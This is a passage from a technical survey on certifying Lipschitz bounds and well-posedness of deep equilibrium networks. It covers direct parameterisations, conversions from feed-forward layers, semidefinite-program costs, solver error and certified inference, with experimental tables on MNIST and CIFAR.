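The alternative, called a direct parameterisation, is to choose a formula for the weights that makes a violation impossible, as Gokhale and colleagues did for contraction. For any square matrix V, the matrix VᵀV is positive semidefinite, because uᵀVᵀVu = ‖Vu‖² ≥ 0. Adding εI with ε > 0 makes it positive definite. So if the formula turns the left-hand side of the inequality into 2VᵀV + 2εI, every V gives a certified network, and ordinary gradient descent can train V without constraints.

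Winston and Kolter did this for their condition that the symmetric part of I − W is at least mI. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and a skew-symmetric part, where skew-symmetric means Sᵀ = −S. The condition restricts only the symmetric part of I − W, which has to be mI plus some positive semidefinite matrix AᵀA. The skew-symmetric part is free, and Bᵀ − B produces all such matrices as B varies. Solving for W gives the monotone network:

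W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

The formula gives 2I − W − Wᵀ = 2mI + 2AᵀA, which is positive definite for every A and B. With m = 1, A = 0 and B = [0 4; 0 0], it gives W = [0 4; −4 0], the weight matrix of the well-posed network whose differential equation does not contract.

With Λ = I, the cruder bound from the section on well-posedness also gives the monotone network a simple Lipschitz bound, γ = ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m. This bound can be loose because it depends on U and W_o only through their norms. For example, if W = 0, U = [1; 0] and W_o = [0 1], the input affects only the first unit and the output depends only on the second. The output is therefore constant, but the bound with m = 1 is 1.

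### Building γ into the formula

Revay and colleagues apply the same idea to the full Lipschitz inequality. They choose γ before training and set

W = I − Ψ(W_oᵀW_o/(2γ) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2γ) + VᵀV + εI + S),

where Ψ = diag(e^d) for a free vector d, and S = N − Nᵀ for a free matrix N. U, W_o, V and the biases are free as well. The multiplier is Λ = Ψ⁻¹, so training chooses it together with the weights.

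To check the formula, multiply it by Λ from the left. Since ΛΨ = I,

ΛW = Λ − W_oᵀW_o/(2γ) − ΛUUᵀΛ/(2γ) − VᵀV − εI − S.

Adding the transpose removes S and doubles everything else:

ΛW + WᵀΛ = 2Λ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ − 2VᵀV − 2εI.

The left-hand side of the Lipschitz inequality is therefore

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ = 2VᵀV + 2εI ≻ 0.

Every network that satisfies the inequality also has this form. Suppose W, U, W_o and Λ satisfy the inequality, and let M be its left-hand side.

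1. Since M ≻ 0, the matrix ½M − εI is still positive semidefinite for a small enough ε > 0. It therefore equals VᵀV for some V.

2. Let S = ½(WᵀΛ − ΛW), which is the skew-symmetric part of Λ(I − W).

3. The symmetric part of Λ(I − W) is ½M plus the two terms with 1/(2γ). Adding S and multiplying by Ψ gives I − W, which is the formula.

So the formula excludes nothing that the inequality allows, apart from a thin layer of networks near the boundary if ε stays fixed.

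A single unit shows how the formula trades the weights against each other. With one unit S is zero, and

w = 1 − (ψW_o² + U²/ψ)/(2γ) − ψ(v² + ε).

The middle term is smallest at ψ = |U/W_o|, so the feedback w can take any value below 1 − |W_oU|/γ, up to the effect of ε. This rearranges to the exact condition γ > |W_oU|/(1 − w) from the section on the Lipschitz proof. For U = W_o = 2 and γ = 1, w must be below −3. The formula leaves the large input and output weights unchanged and adds enough negative feedback to compensate. A feed-forward layer has no feedback, so it would need smaller weights.

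The two-unit chain W = [0 0; 4 0], with U = [1; 0], W_o = [0 1] and its exact bound γ = 4, also has this form. The free variables are

Ψ = diag(¼, 4), VᵀV = [2 −½; −½ ⅛], S = [0 ½; −½ 0] and ε = 0.

The top right corner of W is zero only because −½ from VᵀV cancels ½ from S. After an arbitrary gradient step on V and S, these terms no longer cancel, and the chain gains a feedback loop. The formula still guarantees γ, but it does not preserve a pattern of zeros in W.

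The guarantee adds little training time. On handwritten digits, Revay and colleagues measured 14.8 seconds per pass through the data with γ = 5, compared with 14.4 for the monotone network and 16.1 for a DEQ with unconstrained weights. The unconstrained model sometimes became unstable during training because its equation need not have a solution. For the constrained networks, well-posedness ensures that I − DW is invertible, so the training gradient can always be computed. After training, Λ = Ψ⁻¹ serves as the certificate, and a user can still run the semidefinite program once to look for a smaller γ.

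In convolutional networks, V, U and S can all be convolutions, but W_oᵀW_o cannot if W_o maps an image to a few class scores. W is then not a convolution either, so the fast inverse based on the Fourier transform no longer works. Revay and colleagues therefore switched to FISTA for these networks.

### From feed-forward layers to equilibrium models

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that several families of feed-forward networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound are special cases of the formula for W above, with the same γ. One can therefore train such a network, rewrite it as a DEQ, and continue training from there. This is useful because researchers have more experience with certified feed-forward networks than with DEQs.

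Their main example is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). It transforms a vector h into

h′ = h − 2GΘ⁻¹φ(Gᵀh + b),

where the diagonal matrix Θ is large enough that GᵀG ⪯ Θ. The layer is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason as before. With Δv = GᵀΔh and Δz the change in the output of φ,

‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh′‖² = 4ΔvᵀΘ⁻¹Δz − 4ΔzᵀΘ⁻¹GᵀGΘ⁻¹Δz ≥ 4(Δv − Δz)ᵀΘ⁻¹Δz ≥ 0.

The first inequality uses GᵀG ⪯ Θ and the second is the activation constraint.

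To write a stack of such layers as a DEQ, Havens and colleagues add a block of hidden units that copy the input. These units have the identity as their activation, which is also slope-restricted. The multiplier is Λ = I for the copied input and Λ = 2Θ⁻¹ for each layer. When they substitute all this into the Lipschitz inequality with γ = 1, the blocks off the diagonal cancel. The block for the copied input is zero, and each layer contributes a positive multiple of

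Θ⁻¹ − Θ⁻¹GᵀGΘ⁻¹ ⪰ 0.

Because of the zero block, the network satisfies the inequality only in its non-strict form (⪰), so ε must be 0 in the formula. This causes no problem for a feed-forward network, but once further training introduces cycles, we need either a small positive ε or a separate check of the well-posedness inequality.

The same method covers layers whose weight matrices have norm at most 1 (with Λ = I), the feed-forward layers of Wang and Manchester, and monotone networks with W_o = I and ‖U‖ ≤ m. When converting these monotone networks, Havens and colleagues use the multiplier Λ = I/‖U‖, which keeps γ = 1, because Λ = I may certify only a larger γ. For the more general monotone network W = I − Ψ(AᵀA + Bᵀ − B + mI), they derive the Lipschitz bound ‖Ψ⁻¹U‖/m for the map from x to z.

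### What the converted networks achieved

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, Havens and colleagues first trained an SLL network with four convolutional layers of 8 channels and two dense layers of 512 units. They turned each layer into an equilibrium block with γ = 1 and trained the chain of blocks for another 40 epochs at a very low learning rate. For MNIST, they started from a monotone network with m = 1. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with at least that certified radius:

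| Data | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 108/255 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Monotone | 88.6% | 88.6% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | Converted from monotone | 92.7% | 92.7% | 88.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded DEQ from scratch | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Converted from SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
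| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 39.8% | 28.8% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lipschitz-bounded DEQ from scratch | 29.2% | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Converted from SLL | 40.3% | 29.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

The starting point affects accuracy far more than the equilibrium form does. On CIFAR-10, the DEQ trained from scratch is 20 percentage points less accurate than the converted one, although the formula for W can express both. Converting the SLL network adds at most 1.7 points at any radius in the table. Even this gain may not come from the feedback loops, because no SLL network in the comparison was trained for the same 40 extra epochs. In both MNIST rows, the accuracy equals the certified accuracy at 36/255 to three digits, which would be an odd coincidence, so one of the columns may contain a copying error.

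Havens and colleagues describe these as the best certified accuracies for DEQs at the time, but below those of the largest feed-forward networks. Their models stayed small because the network has to solve for z for every image and the conversion enlarges the convolution filters. The conversion needs a matrix square root, and the square root of a 3 × 3 filter is generally a filter as large as the whole image. Further training would fill in all its entries, so they added a penalty that pushes the outer entries towards zero. They could not scale the method to Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

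### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer research keeps the idea of guarantees by construction but often gives up either the semidefinite condition or the equilibrium. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, work with DEQs in the broad sense, z = f(z, x), where f contains convolutions at several resolutions. They limit the Lipschitz constant κ of f with respect to z by multiplying the constants of its individual operations. If κ < 1, the plain iteration converges. On CIFAR-10, with 10 million parameters, they measured:

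| Bound on κ | Accuracy | Iterations at test time | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1 |
| 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33 |
| 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75 |

Only the model in the last row has a proof of convergence. With κ = 0.03, its hidden units barely influence each other through the loop, so it is close to a feed-forward network. Sato and Iiduka's most important change was to normalise the features by only subtracting their mean. The original model divides by their standard deviation, which can be almost zero. κ limits how strongly the hidden state z responds to itself, not how the output responds to the input x, so it provides no certified radius, and Sato and Iiduka report no certified accuracies.

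*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) builds on SLL for feed-forward networks. It factorises the LMI of a deep residual network to obtain closed formulas for the weights. These formulas cover several inner layers per residual block, where the earlier one covered only one, and they use triangular Cholesky factors instead of computationally demanding matrix square roots.

The recurrent equilibrium network, which Wang and Manchester helped to develop, processes a sequence and solves a DEQ at every time step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the DEQ with a 1-Lipschitz feed-forward network and keeps a direct parameterisation for the rest of the model. One reason for the change is the problem with zeros in the two-unit chain. It is not obvious how to write down free variables for a certified equilibrium layer with a prescribed block structure, such as a convolution.

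Across five tasks, R2DN computed its outputs 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than the models with equilibrium layers. It was slightly worse at modelling the vibrations of an aircraft and at classifying CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, but better at estimating the hidden state of a reaction–diffusion process. The equilibrium layers had strictly triangular weights, so they needed no iterative solver, but they were slow because a graphics processor had to compute their units one after another. Both kinds of model were contracting by construction, but Barbara and colleagues left a comparison with a prescribed γ for future work.

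## How tight and how costly are the bounds in practice?

The bounds can be tight for small fully connected networks. In 2020, Revay and colleagues trained DEQs on the MNIST digits with a Lipschitz bound γ chosen in advance. They then searched for pairs of inputs that gave a large ratio of output distance to input distance. For γ = 0.8, the largest ratio they found was 0.715, so the bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by at most 12%.

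### The 2020 experiments

Every network had 80 hidden ReLU units and trained for 40 passes through the data, which took about 15 seconds each for the DEQs. The last three columns show the share of test images that each network got wrong, first without an attack and then after an attack that could move each image by a distance of up to 5 or 10:

| Network | Certified γ | Largest ratio found | Error | Attack up to 5 | Attack up to 10 |
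|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed γ | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |
| Prescribed γ | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| Prescribed γ | 0.8 | 0.715 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
| Prescribed γ | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| Prescribed γ | 5 | 2.912 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| Well-posed, no prescribed γ | none | 9.8 | 2.03% | 56.0% | 82% |
| Monotone | none | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
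| Unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |

The unconstrained network reached a ratio of 239, more than 300 times that of the network with γ = 0.8, but was only half a percentage point more accurate. The network with γ = 5 made the fewest errors on new images, although it fitted the training data less closely than the others, so a mild limit on γ seems to work as regularisation. Lipschitz margin training, an earlier method for feed-forward networks, did much worse. Its least sensitive network had a ratio of 3.10 and misclassified 12.23% of the images.

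The errors under attack are harder to interpret. At distance 10, the networks with γ = 1 and γ = 5 do worse than the unconstrained one. The attack, a fast gradient method, takes a single step in a direction computed from the gradient. If the gradient changes quickly with the input, as it probably does in the unconstrained network, that step can easily miss the most damaging perturbation. The true worst-case error is therefore at least the number in the table and may be much higher.

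The certificate holds for any attack method. With a Lipschitz bound of γ = 0.2, an input change of length 5 moves the output by at most 1 and the margin over any other class by at most √2. No attack of that size can change the prediction for an image with a margin above √2. Revay and colleagues don't report the margins, so we can't tell how many images this covers.

### What an attack can prove

A pair of inputs with ratio 0.715 shows that L is at least 0.715, and the certificate guarantees that it is at most 0.8. For γ = 5, the same reasoning only places L between 2.912 and 5. The attack may have missed the worst pair, training may not have needed a Lipschitz constant near 5, or the matrix inequality may be too strict for this network. Solving the semidefinite program for the trained weights would show whether a smaller γ also holds.

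For the unconstrained network, the attack gives only a lower bound of 239 on L. The true value could be far larger. It might not exist, since this network is not guaranteed to be well-posed.

The bound was looser for a convolutional network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Revay and colleagues prescribed γ = 2, and the largest ratio they found was 0.8, compared with 8.3 for a monotone network. The certified network made more errors on clean images (22.75% against 19.5%) but fewer under attacks of size 5 (37% against 40%) and size 10 (56% against 72%).

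Revay and colleagues suspect that the bounds are loose because they used one multiplier λ for all 40 channels at each image position, which saved computation. Another likely cause is the constant ε in their formula for W, which they set to 5 so that the solver would converge quickly. This builds a large margin into the Lipschitz inequality. For one unit with U = W_o = 1 and γ = 2, the formula with ε = 5 keeps w below about −1.29, so the true Lipschitz constant is at most 0.44, while the certified bound is 2. Larger input and output weights could bring the true constant closer to γ, but the networks trained for only five passes through the data, which may have been too few for the weights to grow enough.

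### A bound that needs no solver

For monotone networks, the bound γ = ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m from the previous section can be computed from only three numbers. In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) derived it from the margin m in the condition on I − W. It holds in the Euclidean norm for every slope-restricted activation.

This formula is a special case of the Lipschitz inequality. With Λ = λI, the left-hand side of that inequality is at least

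2λm − (‖W_o‖² + λ²‖U‖²)/γ

times the identity. This is positive if γ > (‖W_o‖² + λ²‖U‖²)/(2λm), and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = ‖W_o‖/‖U‖, where it equals ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m. A semidefinite program that can choose any diagonal Λ therefore never gives a worse bound.

Pabbaraju and colleagues wanted a bound that does not weaken with depth, because a DEQ behaves like an infinitely deep network. They also bounded how much the output changes when the weights change, and used this to derive guarantees about errors on new data. Their bounds extend to convolutional models that work at several resolutions.

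### Semidefinite programs built for ReLU

The Lipschitz inequality ignores the biases and treats all slope-restricted activations alike. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, use everything that is known about a ReLU network. They start from the linear complementarity problem that is equivalent to the equation for z. Its conditions are exact but not convex, because they require the products z_i(z_i − v_i) to be zero, where v = Wz + Ux + b. Chen and colleagues relax them in a standard way. Stack 1, x and z into one vector h. All the products are then entries of the matrix hhᵀ, which is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition turns the problem into a semidefinite program, and its maximum can only be larger than the true one. They built three certificates this way:

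- The Robustness Model takes one image and a region around it, and finds an upper bound on the score of a rival class minus the score of the predicted class. If the bound is negative for all nine rivals, no input in the region changes the prediction.
- The Lipschitz Model bounds the Lipschitz constant over a large region that contains all the images. It adds unknowns for the slopes of the units.
- The Ellipsoid Model finds a small ellipsoid that contains every output the region can produce, and then checks whether a rival class wins anywhere in it.

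The first two work for any ℓ_q norm. Chen and colleagues set up the third for the Euclidean norm and for the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel. They tested all three on a monotone network with 87 hidden units and m = 20, using the first 100 MNIST test images and a laptop. The table shows the percentage of images that each method certified. The last column shows the percentage for which a multi-step attack failed, which no valid certificate can exceed:

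| Allowed change | Robustness Model | Ellipsoid Model | Lipschitz Model | ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 91 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, 0.01 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 0 | 99 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The Robustness Model is the most precise and the slowest, at about 1,350 seconds per image. The Ellipsoid Model takes about 500 seconds per image. The Lipschitz Model computes one bound for all images, which takes 1,500 to 1,900 seconds in total. For a change of 0.05 per pixel, even the Robustness Model could not certify 58 images on which the attack also failed, so it is unknown whether those images are robust.

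In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz Model took half an hour to compute and lowered the closed formula's bound only from 4.80 to 4.67. In the ℓ∞ norm, it lowered the bound from 824 to 109. The closed formula gives a Euclidean bound, and converting it to ℓ∞ introduces a factor of √784 = 28, because changing all 784 pixels by the same amount produces a Euclidean change 28 times that amount. For a change of 0.01 per pixel, certifying an image requires a margin of about 7 with the Lipschitz Model's bound and about 53 with the converted one.

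Chen and colleagues conclude that monotone DEQs are much more robust to Euclidean changes than to ℓ∞ changes. But they compare the two at the same radius, 0.1, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can have a Euclidean length of 2.8. Their results therefore don't show which kind of change is more dangerous at equal Euclidean length.

Chen and colleagues' 4.67 is also not directly comparable with Revay and colleagues' 0.8, because Chen and colleagues divided all pixel values by 0.3081 before feeding them to the network. In terms of the original pixel values, 4.67 becomes about 15. They also did not run the far smaller semidefinite program with diagonal multipliers on their network, so it is unclear how much of their small Euclidean gain it would have achieved.

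### Working in the ℓ∞ norm from the start

If the changes of interest are small but affect every pixel, one can measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm throughout. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, did this, also in 2021. For each row of W, add the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the others, and let μ be the largest of these sums:

μ = max over i of (w_ii + Σ_(j≠i) |w_ij|).

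If μ < 1, the network is well-posed for every slope-restricted activation, and its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is at most

‖W_o‖_∞‖U‖_∞/(1 − max(μ, 0)),

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. No semidefinite program is necessary. The general version gives each hidden unit its own weight in the norm. With free weights, it accepts exactly the same matrices W as the weighted ℓ₁ test from the section on contraction.

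The bound does not account for negative feedback. For one unit with w = −3, the formula gives |W_oU|, four times the true value, because the proof treats the response to the input and the strength of the feedback separately. It assumes that the unit is fully active for the response and inactive for the feedback.

On MNIST, with 100 hidden units, a network trained under the condition μ ≤ 0.95 reached 97.72% accuracy, compared with 97.62% for a monotone network. The bound itself becomes useful only if training penalises it. These are the ℓ∞ bounds for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the margin an image needs if every input value may change by 0.004:

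| Network | ℓ∞ bound | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, converted from ‖W_o‖‖U‖/m | 5,398 | 43 |
| ℓ∞ network, no penalty | 6,045 | 48 |
| ℓ∞ network, weak penalty | 249 | 2.0 |
| ℓ∞ network, strong penalty | 116 | 0.93 |

Jafarpour and colleagues found that the ℓ∞ network without a penalty withstood attacks better than the monotone one, although its bound is larger. Bounds in the thousands are too loose to rank networks by. The ℓ∞ networks also trained faster, taking 75 seconds per pass instead of 102.

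### How the cost grows

The certificates differ greatly in the size of the matrix that must be positive semidefinite. For Chen and colleagues' network with 784 inputs, 87 hidden units and 10 classes, the Robustness and Ellipsoid Models need 872 rows (one for each input and hidden unit, plus one). The Lipschitz Model needs 1,937, because it has two sets of unknowns for the inputs and four for the hidden units. Chen and colleagues put the limit of their solver, Mosek, at somewhat under 5,000 rows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the Lipschitz Model would exceed that limit with the 6,144 rows it needs for the inputs alone.

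The program with diagonal multipliers does not have this problem. The Lipschitz inequality contains U only through the product UUᵀ, which is n × n whatever the image size. We can therefore factor UUᵀ as RRᵀ, with R square, and use R in place of U. For 80 hidden units, this reduces the matrix from 864 rows to 160, and the program still has only 81 unknowns.

The number of hidden units, n, remains the obstacle, especially in convolutional networks, where every channel has a unit at every image position. With 40 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, n is 40,960. A single dense n × n matrix then takes up more than 13 gigabytes, and a general-purpose solver needs several such matrices and has to factorise them repeatedly.

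Published certificates have therefore been obtained in two ways. For small DEQs, a semidefinite solver is run after training, and Chen and colleagues' network, with 87 hidden units, is typical of the size solvers have handled. Larger DEQs, such as the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of Havens and colleagues, satisfy the inequality by construction, so they don't need a solver.

A third option is to give up semidefinite programming. In *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Müller (2021) called existing certificates either imprecise or severely limited in scale. Müller proposed a verifier that follows whole sets of inputs through the fixed-point iteration and uses a convex relaxation to check whether one set contains another.

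### Larger models with a different guarantee

The 10-million-parameter models of Sato and Iiduka from the previous section limit κ, the response of the hidden state to itself, but do not certify an input-output bound. In principle, the strictest model is not far from one. If the layer f(z, x) also has a Lipschitz constant ℓ with respect to x, then

‖Δz‖ ≤ κ‖Δz‖ + ℓ‖Δx‖, and so ‖Δz‖ ≤ ℓ‖Δx‖/(1 − κ).

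For κ = 0.03, the feedback adds only about 3% to ℓ. One would still have to bound ℓ and the Lipschitz constant of the final classifier, and Sato and Iiduka omit input processing from their calculation. The argument fails for their more accurate models, which have κ = 1.0 and κ = 14.43.

The experiments also suggest that κ is a loose estimate, since it is a product of worst cases. Removing the limit on the convolutions from the model with κ = 1.0 allowed a larger κ in theory, yet the average number of iterations at test time fell from 4.8 to 3.7, and accuracy rose from 91.44% to 91.94%.

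### When the solver stops early

All these certificates concern the exact solution z, but a computer stops at an approximation. Let ε now stand for the solver's error, so that each computed z lies within ε of the true one. By the triangle inequality, two computed outputs can differ by as much as

γ‖Δx‖ + 2‖W_o‖ε.

This reduces the certified radius by 2‖W_o‖ε/γ. In the first section, a margin of 1 and γ = 0.8 gave a radius of 0.88, which covers a shift of every pixel by 0.03 (length 0.84). With ‖W_o‖ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the radius falls to 0.83, so the certificate no longer covers that shift.

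Solver error also affects the attacks. If two inputs are very close together, the second term can dominate, and the measured ratio can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Revay and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻² in training and 10⁻⁴ in their tests.

The distance ε between the computed vector ẑ and the exact equilibrium z can't be measured directly, because z is unknown. A solver can instead measure the residual r, the distance between ẑ and φ(Wẑ + Ux + b). If each step of the plain iteration multiplies the distance between any two points by at most κ < 1, then ε ≤ r/(1 − κ). Borisevich (2026) includes this classical bound in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* and warns that r must also account for rounding errors in computing φ.

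Monotone networks have a similar bound even if the plain iteration diverges:

1. Let e = ẑ − φ(Wẑ + Ux + b), so that ‖e‖ = r. Compare the exact solution z with the vector φ(Wẑ + Ux + b), and call their difference Δz. The inputs of the activation then differ by Δv = W(Δz + e).

2. The activation constraint with Λ = I gives Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀWe. The left-hand side is at least m‖Δz‖², so ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖W‖r/m.

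3. Since ẑ − z = Δz + e, the error is at most ε = (1 + ‖W‖/m)r.

For the two-unit network with weights ±4, m is 1 and ‖W‖ is 4, so the error is at most five times the residual. Networks that need a different Λ satisfy the same bound in the norm weighted by Λ.

The semidefinite solver that finds Λ is also accurate only to within a tolerance, but one can remove this error afterwards by raising ρ slightly, rounding Λ̂ and ρ to nearby fractions, and checking in exact arithmetic that the matrix is positive definite.

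### Certified inference

Borisevich fixes a desired accuracy of 2⁻ᵇ and asks how much computation it takes to find z with a proof that it is that accurate. His method, published in September 2026, starts from a known solution for one input and moves the input gradually towards the one of interest. At each stage, a few Newton steps lead from the last solution to the next.

The method needs three bounds that hold near the path. K bounds the inverse of I − DW, where D contains the slopes of the activations. B bounds how fast the equation changes with the input, and H bounds how fast the derivative changes with z. The theorem takes a radius r ≤ 1 that satisfies KHr ≤ ¼ and fits inside the region where these bounds hold. To reach an accuracy of 2⁻ᵇ, the method uses at least 2KB/r stages with b + 2 Newton steps each. For K = 5, B = 2 and H = 1, one can take r = 0.05. An accuracy of 2⁻²⁰, about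 one millionth, then requires 400 stages and 8,800 Newton steps. The proof accounts for rounding errors, and the proof checker Lean has verified its quantitative core.

For a monotone network, K = 1 + ‖W‖/m holds everywhere, by the same calculation as for the residual. This theorem requires a smooth activation, so it covers tanh but not ReLU.

The total computation is polynomial in b and the problem size if K, B, H and 1/r are polynomially bounded and a valid certificate is available. Borisevich also describes a version with a fixed time limit, which returns either a certified answer or "inconclusive". An inconclusive result doesn't mean that the equation has no solution or that finding one is hard.

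This guarantee concerns the accuracy of z for a given input, so it supplies the ε in the formula above but not γ. It also applies to some networks that are not well-posed, even along paths where two solutions merge. In those cases the result is the solution connected to the chosen starting point, and there may be others. The output can then depend on the path as well as the input, so a Lipschitz bound on y as a function of x no longer makes sense.
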